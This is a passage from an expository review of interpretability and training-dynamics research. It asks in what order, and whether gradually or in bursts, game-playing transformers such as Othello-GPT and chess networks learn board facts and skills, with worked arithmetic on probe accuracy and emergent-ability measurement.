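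One of the skills studied is getting out of check in chess. Networks with 9.7 million weights were trained from scratch, using different batch sizes, until they gave 60% of their probability to legal moves when in check.

| Sequences per step (from Marosi and Antal) | Tokens needed | Steps, calculated from the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 million | 1,950 |
| 64 | 118 million | 900 |
| 256 | 389 million | 740 |

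The network with the smallest batches took the most steps to learn the skill but the fewest tokens. Loss is a more consistent measure of when networks learn the skill, at least across network sizes. With batches of 64 sequences, networks with 9.7, 24 and 64 million weights all reached the 60% level at a background loss of about 2.2 nats.

The same regularity holds for other skills. For each skill, Marosi and Antal fitted a curve of competence against background loss to one seed of the smaller networks, then used it to predict competence in the other seeds and the larger networks. Over 98 such runs and 21 skills in chess, Othello and other domains, the median error was 0.031 in log odds, or about half a percentage point at a competence of 75%.

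If each skill follows its own curve over loss, skills reach their chosen levels in the same order across seeds and sizes, unless their onsets are very close together. This is good evidence that a fixed order is possible, but it concerns the probabilities a network gives to moves, and a probe might be able to decode a fact well before the network's moves reflect it. The study also includes probes, scored against a random network, but gives no onset for any individual board fact.

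It doesn't rank the skills either. For chess, Marosi and Antal define king-safety competence as

*q* = *P*(legal) / [*P*(legal) + *P*(king left in danger)]

and place the onset where *q* reaches 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80. They also tracked Othello skills, and analysed four in detail, including passing when no move is legal and playing the only legal move. For the forced pass, the onset is the point at which the network gives the pass token a probability of 0.4. Sorting these onsets would partly rank the levels that the experimenters chose.

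### How the training games move an onset

To delay a skill, Marosi and Antal left the games intact but counted only some of the skill's positions towards the loss. When they counted only 10% of the positions in which a player was in check, king safety emerged at a loss 0.29 to 0.49 nats lower. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no effect. The delay barely depended on model size, changing by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase between 9.7 million and 3 billion weights. In Othello, counting fewer forced passes delayed that skill too.

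Across all sizes, the delay at *q* = 0.75 approximately follows

delay = 0.77 · (1 − *f*^0.28)

where *f* is the fraction of positions kept. Keeping half of them gives a delay of about 0.14 nats. Two skills with onsets closer together than that could swap places if one became half as common in the training signal. An order that is stable across seeds and sizes may therefore still depend on the games.

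The results also show why the onset level must be chosen carefully. Competence levels off for a while at about 0.66, and an onset measured there gives a delay that grows by 0.04 to 0.06 nats for each tenfold increase in size. Where the curves are flat, a small difference between them moves the crossing point far. A headroom share of one half could also fall on a flat stretch, so researchers should check the order at several levels.

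### Which facts depend on which

Occupied squares are usually expected to become decodable first, then the identity of the pieces or discs, then attacks or flips. This expectation rests on three premises: later facts depend on earlier ones, networks learn easier computations sooner, and each fact lowers the loss as soon as the network represents it.

The dependence between occupancy and ownership is partly a matter of definition. A probe that correctly labels a square mine, yours or empty also correctly identifies whether it is occupied, so its accuracy on occupancy can't be lower than its accuracy on ownership. Ownership could still have the larger headroom share, because the two facts have different floors.

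Othello-GPT also seems to compute ownership from occupancy. The neuron described earlier, which responds to a move at A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied, changes the record of who owns B4, C4 and D4. The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces this mechanism and argues that the network applies it in all games.

Flips and ownership depend on each other. If *c*ₙ stands for the owners after move *n* and *f*ₙ for the discs that move *n* flips, then

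*f*ₙ depends on *c*ₙ₋₁ and move *n*

*c*ₙ depends on *c*ₙ₋₁, *f*ₙ and move *n*

A comment on the blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) explains why a transformer can't have one component that calculates all flips. To calculate the flips for the current move, the component would need the owner of each disc after the earlier moves, which depends on its own outputs for those moves. Only later layers can read those outputs, and by then the component has already run on the current move. The network has to combine partly computed boards instead.

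*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), based on a bachelor's thesis, suggests how the network tracks disc colours. Attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip. In one example, the network's record at position 19 in the move list wrongly listed D3 as the opponent's. The next attention layer used the disc's flip at position 16 to change the record to "mine". The feed-forward part of the same layer then marked D3 as flipped by the latest move and changed the record to "yours".

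To test the idea, Maar kept only the residual stream's average and the parts of the stream that encode flips and ownership, and passed them through the attention layers. For occupied squares, the probe's reading of the result matched its reading of the real attention output 81.8% of the time, or 76.8% when only the flip directions were kept. The approximation is rough, but it suggests that the network uses earlier flips to compute current ownership. If so, flips could become readable before ownership or together with it, rather than after it as usually expected.

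A reader of chess games in UCI notation can track the pieces without knowing which squares they attack. In PGN, the reader has to infer which square a piece left by working out which pieces could have reached its destination, so something close to a map of attacks helps. Pieces and attacks would therefore probably become decodable closer together in training under PGN than under UCI, though this is inferred from the notations and not measured.

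An older study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), examined what DeepMind's program learned as it trained by playing chess against itself. It found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and representations that emerged during training, although none of the concepts were in the network at the start. But AlphaZero, like the network of Mészáros and colleagues, receives the position as input, so the study covers only facts computed from a known board. It can't show whether a network that reads only moves learns the board first. AlphaZero's training games also changed as it improved, which makes it harder to separate the order in which it learned concepts from the order in which it trained on different kinds of position.

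### Teaching a skill at different checkpoints

Another way to test whether one skill depends on others is to teach it at different points in training. Marosi and Antal excluded in-check positions from the loss when training chess networks, then restored them at various checkpoints. A network with 9.7 million weights needed 216 steps to learn legal replies to check after training on 77 million tokens, but 7 steps after training on 619 million. Progress on the rest of chess had made the skill much easier to learn.

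A control experiment shows that earlier training had taught the network something specifically useful for real chess, not just made it learn faster in general. The control replaced the correct answers with a fixed shuffle of the move labels. Networks starting from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn the real and shuffled rules, within a factor of 1.06. After 77 million tokens of ordinary training, the shuffled rule took 1.6 times as many tokens to learn as the real one, and after 619 million it took 12.7 times as many.

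Othello gave a similar result for the forced pass. Networks that had never received a training signal for passing usually learned it within about eight steps when taught late in training, but one network taught much earlier had not learned it after 306 steps. The later networks may have already represented the absence of legal moves and only needed to connect it to the pass token.

These experiments support the idea that skills build on earlier learning, but they don't identify the board facts involved. Marosi and Antal tested one candidate, which squares are attacked, by removing eight directions in the residual stream through which this fact influences king moves. The networks then needed only 2.9% more tokens to learn to answer checks than networks with eight random directions removed. The edit removed 50% to 64% of the influence, so the networks may have used what was left or learned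 to answer checks another way.

### Easy to compute and easy to learn

Empty squares in Othello are the strongest case for the premise that easier facts become decodable first. The model can find them with one attention step, whereas determining which player owns a disc takes several layers. The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes finding empty squares as "fairly easy".

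But a computation that takes few layers isn't necessarily quick to learn. How long gradient descent takes to find the right weights depends on what the network can already do. In the shuffled-label experiment, two rules that were equally hard to learn from scratch differed more than tenfold in difficulty later in training. Counting the operations that the rules require can therefore suggest which fact is learned first from a random start, but it is less reliable for predicting which facts follow.

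How easy a board fact is to infer also depends on the notation. PGN usually includes the moving piece's type and UCI doesn't, so if easier facts become decodable first, the order might differ between the two formats.

### What each fact is worth in nats

A network that gives equal probability to all 60 playable squares has a loss of ln 60, or 4.09 nats. If it encodes which squares are empty and spreads its probability equally over those, the loss is the natural logarithm of their number. If it also encodes which moves are legal and spreads its probability equally over only those, the loss is the natural logarithm of the number of legal moves. A typical Othello position has about 10 legal moves, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The two positions below use assumed counts.

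| Assumed position | Gain from knowing the empty squares | Further gain from knowing the legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 40 empty squares, 10 legal moves | ln 60 − ln 40 = 0.41 | ln 40 − ln 10 = 1.39 |
| 10 empty squares, 5 legal moves | ln 60 − ln 10 = 1.79 | ln 10 − ln 5 = 0.69 |

Legality brings more than three times as much reward as occupancy in the earlier position, but less than half as much in the later one. Occupancy, the easier fact, is therefore also the more rewarded one late in the game but not earlier. A probe study that tested only positions after move 50 might find a different order from one that tested positions around move 20, because the training signal differs at those moves.

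Over a full game of 60 moves, the number of empty squares falls from 60 to 1, and the average gain from occupancy is

ln 60 − ln(60!)/60 ≈ 0.95 nats per move

A network that knew only which squares were empty would therefore have an average loss of about 3.14 nats. The Othello checkpoints at which Marosi and Antal restored the forced passes had background losses between 2.12 and 2.86 nats. Those losses exclude positions with fewer than two legal moves, which mostly come late in the game, and excluding the same positions from the first calculation would raise its result above 3.14. All of these networks had therefore already learned more than which squares were empty. The calculation can't show whether they knew who owned the discs, because rougher information about which moves are legal also lowers the loss.

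Occupancy can improve a network's predictions directly, because a network that represents a square as occupied can stop predicting moves there. Representing a disc as black helps only if the network also has a rule that connects black discs with legal moves. Flips help even less directly, mainly by keeping the record of ownership correct. The gain of 1.39 nats therefore comes from ownership and the rules that use it together, and either may help little without the other. This weakens the premise that every fact improves predictions as soon as the network represents it.

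A network can also learn board facts without being directly rewarded for them, as Rofin and colleagues found for the ownership of discs irrelevant to the next move. In chess, Marosi and Antal examined a 64-million-weight network that had never received a training signal for positions in check. It still gave 48% of its probability to moves that left the king in check, compared with 2% for an ordinary network. Among legal replies, however, its top-ranked move was the one actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the ordinary network and 30% for a random choice. A test based on legal moves would therefore have suggested, wrongly, that the network had learned little about answering checks. A probe could likewise find a board fact well before the network's moves reflect it.

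### Rough rules before a full board

The expected order treats ownership as a single fact that the network either has or lacks. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues instead think that the network combines many rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right. When one rule makes a mistake, others usually correct it in the same layer or a later one.

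Some of these rules don't involve ownership. A legal move always lands next to an occupied square, and Lin and colleagues found that the network tends to give higher scores to illegal moves next to a disc than to other illegal moves. They suspect that it has learned this as a rough test of legality. If 20 of the 40 empty squares in the earlier example are next to a disc, the test lowers the loss from ln 40 to ln 20. That gain of 0.69 nats is half of what the network would gain by knowing exactly which moves are legal. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game. A network could therefore become much better at predicting moves before a probe could read who owns the discs.

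Rules about legality can also be very specific. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In layers 4 to 6, Lin and colleagues found neurons that identify 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 above 0.99, counting only neurons devoted to a single move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a later study using decision trees, supports this picture. It replaced the neurons that short rules describe well with the rules themselves, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons sharply reduced its performance.

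It is less clear that such rules produce the board itself. Maar looked for neurons that detect when a particular line of discs has to flip, and found many candidates. He then switched off all the other neurons to see whether the candidates could still flip the right discs. They did no better than a network with every neuron switched off, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. He calls this mild evidence against the heuristics account, but he tested only one kind of rule and says his code may contain an error.

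Chess skills can also form in separate parts. Marosi and Antal took a network trained only on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% on new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on examples of blocking raised the probability in those positions to 89%. Each set of examples had only one training run, but the results suggest that "answering a check" covers several skills that begin to form separately.

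If ownership in Othello forms in the same piecemeal way, its onset is an average over many squares and patterns. A probe might decode the owners of discs near the centre before it can reliably identify empty squares at the edge, even if the average curve for occupancy rises first. Testing this would require separate onsets for each square and stage of the game, with a floor for each. An order that held only for the averages would be a weaker result than one that held square by square.

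## Whether the board sharpens gradually or in bursts

A rise in headroom share is a burst if it takes up a small part of training, but what counts as small depends on what the rise is compared with. Let *t*₁₀ and *t*₉₀ be the steps at which the share reaches 0.1 and 0.9. In a run of *T* steps, the rise takes up (*t*₉₀ − *t*₁₀)/*T* of training. Training for longer shrinks this fraction but doesn't change the ratio *t*₉₀/*t*₁₀. The three board facts below are invented.

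| Invented fact, run of 1.2 million steps | *t*₁₀ | *t*₉₀ | Fraction of the run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1.5% | 10 |
| B | 400,000 | 800,000 | 33% | 2 |
| C | 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.7% | 1.2 |

On a linear axis, A rises almost vertically at the left edge of the plot, but on a logarithmic axis it rises gently across a sixth of the plot. B's rise takes up a third of the linear plot but only a twentieth of the logarithmic one. C is steep on both. Under a strict criterion, such as a fraction below 5% and a ratio below 2, only C counts as a burst. These limits are a convention, but setting them in advance stops a researcher from later picking the axis that suits the conclusion. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues changed most in the first tenth of training, so its curve could resemble either A or C.

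Other definitions are looser. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) defines a phase transition as a lasting inflection in the loss, which any S-shaped curve has, however slow. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, place the start of a breakthrough at the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

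where *f* is the measured curve and Δ a fixed number of steps. The formula finds the point of greatest acceleration. Since even a slow curve has such a point, it can date a burst but can't show that one happened.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make any rise look sudden. For example, a rise entirely within the MetaOthello gap between epochs 5 and 50 could have any ratio from 1 to 10. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommend checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals, such as steps 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Even this spacing is too wide for the strict criterion, because a rise between two neighbouring checkpoints could have a ratio of 3 or slightly more.

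Gaps between saved checkpoints can also make separate rises look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) raises this possibility for BERT, a language model that seemed to get better at using short and long contexts at the same time. The improvement came at a stage of training with fewer saved checkpoints.

### From squares to whole boards

A reader of Karvonen's blog post pointed out that his 99.2% accuracy per square is consistent with getting only 50% of positions entirely right, and asked whether he had checked this. No one answered directly in the comment thread.

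If a probe gets each square right with probability *a*, independently of the others, it gets the whole board right with probability *a*⁶⁴. The last column of the table gives the possible range without assuming independence.

| Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board | Whole-board accuracy if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0 to 0.98 |
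| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.064 | 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.999 |

For a given per-square accuracy, whole-board accuracy is lowest when the errors are spread over as many boards as possible and highest when they are concentrated on a few. If per-square accuracy is 99.2%, whole-board accuracy can be anywhere from 49% to 99.2%, and it would be 60% if errors were independent. The reader's 50% is close to the minimum.

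This arithmetic can make a smooth rise look sudden. Suppose the error per square starts at 0.19, as for Garg's board without flips, and halves every 10,000 steps. The headroom share per square reaches 0.1 after about 1,500 steps and 0.9 after 33,000, so the ratio of the later step count to the earlier one is 22. If errors are independent, whole-board accuracy reaches 0.1 only after 24,000 steps and 0.9 after 69,000, a ratio of 2.8. The whole-board rise takes more steps than the per-square rise but looks steeper because it follows a long flat stretch. The strength of this effect depends on how the errors shrink. If they fell in proportion to 1/*t* instead, the ratios would be 9 for squares and about 21 for whole boards.

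In practice, errors on different squares aren't independent. All the discs that an Othello move traps in one line flip together, so a network that misses the line gets all of them wrong. If it gets the player to move wrong after a skipped turn, it swaps "mine" and "yours" on every disc. In chess, a network that misses a knight's move will usually be wrong about both the square the knight left and the one it reached. Errors also cluster because some positions are harder than others.

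All of this concentrates errors on fewer boards and raises whole-board accuracy. If the 64 squares formed 32 pairs that were always right or wrong together, 99% accuracy per square would make 72% of boards (0.99³²) entirely right, instead of 53% with independent squares. Cao and colleagues measured 99.4% accuracy per square over 58,000 Othello positions. If errors were independent, 68% of boards would be entirely right, but the true figure could be anywhere between 62% and 99.4%, and finding it requires counting the correct boards.

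### How averages hide jumps

Averaging over squares can create the opposite illusion, making sudden jumps look gradual. If a network learns one square every 1,000 steps, and each square's headroom share jumps from 0 to 1 at once, the average share rises in an almost straight line, passing 0.1 at step 7,000 and 0.9 at step 58,000. If a probe reads each unlearned square correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, whole-board accuracy for the same network shows a single late burst, passing 0.1 only at step 54,000 and 0.9 at step 64,000.

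The spread of the average rise combines two things. If one measures spread as a standard deviation in steps,

(spread of the average rise)² = (spread of the squares' onset times)² + (typical width of one square's rise)²

where onset means the centre of a square's rise. A wide average curve can come from slow squares, from fast squares with scattered onsets, or from both. Only separate curves can distinguish them.

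Language models provide evidence that scattered jumps can produce smooth averages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a network with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

loss(*t*) ≈ final loss + *D* · [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))]

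Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), *D* is the size of the drop, τ its centre and λ its steepness. The middle 80% of the drop takes 4.4/λ steps. Most of a token's improvement came in one short stretch, and the spread of the centres largely reproduced the smooth fall of the average loss. In runs with different random seeds, the same token's loss dropped at similar times. A fitted S-curve can also describe a slow decline, so the evidence for a jump is how narrow the drops are.

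The loss curve for a single example can also hide several jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a network to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose losses fell at the same time. These groups corresponded to digit positions. When they split each example's loss change by direction of movement in the network's weights, they also found the skill of carrying a digit. The curve for a single Othello square could mix several skills too, since a disc on D3 can flip along a row, a column or a diagonal.

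### Parts that help only together

The main argument for bursts is that some components are useful only in combination. For a simple model, let *a* be the strength of a network's record of disc ownership and *b* the strength of the rule that uses it, with a loss of ½(1 − *ab*)². Gradient descent changes *a* at a rate of *b*(1 − *ab*), so *a* barely grows while *b* is close to zero, and the reverse is also true. If the two start equal, their product *p* = *ab* follows

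d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0.01, the product reaches 0.1 at time 3.5 and 0.9 at time 5.7, a ratio of 1.6. A component that helps on its own, with a loss of ½(1 − *a*)², starts at zero and reaches the same levels at times 0.1 and 2.3, a ratio of 22. Both rises take 2.2 units of time, but the product's comes after a long plateau.

Induction heads are the best-known example of such a combination. These attention heads continue repeated text: if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, they make "B" more likely. An attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in a later layer attends to a token marked "A". Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that this ability forms abruptly. According to the Bau Lab notes, the rise happened between about 2 and 2.5 billion training tokens, a ratio of 1.25.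 These figures are rough, and according to another passage in the notes, the sharp increase took only about 50 million tokens. In the same notes, the marking heads formed earlier, at around 1.5 billion tokens, so they may have been useful on their own.

Another precedent is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A small network learns to answer its training examples in modular arithmetic, fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets those right too. Nanda and others later found that a general method had been developing gradually inside the network, alongside the memorised answers, before accuracy on new examples jumped.

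Grokking in this strict sense requires a gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. Rofin and colleagues trained their Othello network on each game only once, so every game was new to it and no such gap could form. The MetaOthello networks trained on their games 250 times, so a gap could have formed there.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a similar result for parity, the task of deciding whether certain bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. The error drops abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually. If Othello networks learn in the same way, a probe could detect a faint record of the board before it is strong enough to affect the moves. Probe accuracy would then rise gradually even if the rate of legal moves jumped.

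*In-Context Algebra* (2025) finds both gradual and sudden learning in the same transformers, which solve algebra problems using facts given earlier in the sequence. Their loss went through the same series of drops and plateaus across seeds. They learned to copy earlier facts during a sharp drop in loss, first word for word and then with the two operands swapped. Later, they learned to recognise identity elements and rule out wrong answers at the same time, without a sharp transition. The paper suggests that these later skills build on copying. Such a dependency may therefore fix the order in which skills are learned without making the later ones emerge suddenly.

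The clearest example of sudden learning in a board game is the forced pass in Othello. When Marosi and Antal's networks were taught it late in training, they usually learned it within about eight steps. This shows how fast a network can connect parts it probably already has, not how fast it builds a representation of the board.

### When the measure creates the jump

Much of the debate about sudden learning concerns model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the apparent jump in ability often comes from how the task is scored. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and a task requires *L* correct tokens, its accuracy is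 roughly *p*^*L*. When *L* is large, accuracy can seem to rise abruptly even though *p* rises smoothly. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation. The whole-board formula is the same one with *L* = 64.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument that sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but a score that counts wrong digits improved smoothly for the same answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. A small test could also hide early progress on boards. If each square is read with 90% accuracy and errors are independent,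 about one board in 850 would be entirely correct, so a test of 200 positions would probably show none.

Even per-square accuracy has a threshold, because the probe's answer for one square in one position changes from wrong to right when the correct class becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smoothly growing score produces a sudden pass when it crosses a fixed threshold. Averaging over many positions smooths out these jumps only if they happen at different times. Plotting the probability the probe assigns to the correct class avoids the problem.

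Several replies argue that some jumps remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints of language models on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that improvement starts late, but it could still be gradual after that.

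*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks trained on addition with different random seeds. On numbers of unfamiliar length, the networks' results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token. Because that measure depends entirely on the worst token, it resembles whole-board accuracy more than per-square accuracy. Even so, averaging over runs can mislead, since the average of successful and failed runs may describe none of them.

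The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below their cut-off, despite the final rise of 70 points. The survey also lists tasks on which jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and some translation. Wei doesn't find the "mirage" argument convincing either, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

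*Emergent abilities and grokking* accepts the arithmetic but notes that many real tasks do require every part to be right. In Othello, the number of squares that must be right is usually much smaller than 64. To recognise a move that traps two discs, a network must have the contents of four squares right: the empty one, the two discs and the mover's disc at the far end. If errors are independent, 95% accuracy per square makes all four correct 81% of the time, compared with 4% for the whole board. Whole-board accuracy therefore greatly exaggerates how suddenly a network becomes able to use its board.

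### Many squares and many rules

The argument for gradual growth is that the network has many things to learn. If Othello-GPT combines many rough rules, as Lin and colleagues argue, each rule improves its representation of the board in only some positions. Common patterns provide more training signal than rare ones, so the network probably learns the rules at different times. Average probe accuracy would then rise quickly at first and more slowly as the network learned the rarer patterns, even if it learned each rule in a burst.

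If many squares relied on a shared mechanism, probe accuracy on them would improve together. Maar's proposal that attention copies a disc's colour after its latest flip is an example, because the same operation could serve much of the board. The table lists the results expected under each account, not measurements.

| Curves split by | One shared mechanism forms in a burst | Many separate rules form one by one |
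|---|---|---|
| Square | Most squares rise within the same short stretch | Onsets differ from square to square |
| Distance from the centre | Similar onsets at each distance | Different onsets at each distance |
| Move number | Positions from all stages of the game improve together | Stages with common patterns improve first |
| Number of flips | Discs with any number of flips improve together | Discs with different numbers of flips improve at different times |

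Comparisons by distance from the centre need care. A disc in the middle of the board can flip along four lines, a disc on an edge only along that edge, and a disc in a corner never. A baseline that ignores flips is therefore always right about corners, so a probe can't improve on it there. Central discs give a network the most practice with flips but also have the longest histories, so it's hard to say whether the network should learn them first or last.

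Splitting probe scores by move number has a similar complication, because scores for late positions could lag even if the mechanism is shared, as small errors have more moves in which to build up. Raw prediction loss can't replace probe scores here, because it also depends on the number of legal moves. Chawla and colleagues note that a loss of 2.0 nats may be perfect in a position with many legal moves and poor in one with few.

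Accuracy could follow the most distinctive curve when discs are grouped by how many times they have flipped. A network that ignores flips gets a disc's color right after zero or two flips and wrong after one. If it then learned to detect that a disc had flipped, but not how many times, it would be right about discs that flipped once and wrong about those that flipped twice. Accuracy on twice-flipped discs would fall before it recovered, and an average over all discs could hide the dip.

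Othello's symmetry can also be used to test, within a single run, whether the training data determine when a network learns each square. The starting position stays the same when reflected across either long diagonal or rotated by 180 degrees, so in random games the squares C5, D6, E3 and F4 have equivalent histories. Most other squares also belong to groups of four. If the data determine the timing, squares in the same group should have similar onsets. Widely scattered onsets within groups would point to chance, such as the random starting weights.

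No published study seems to have tested any of these predictions with probe curves over training. Rofin and colleagues compare the four central squares with the 12 around them, but they report only totals for the whole training run. Marosi and Antal's experiments with knight checks and blocking come closer to showing that skills form in separate parts, but they measured move probabilities, not probe accuracy.
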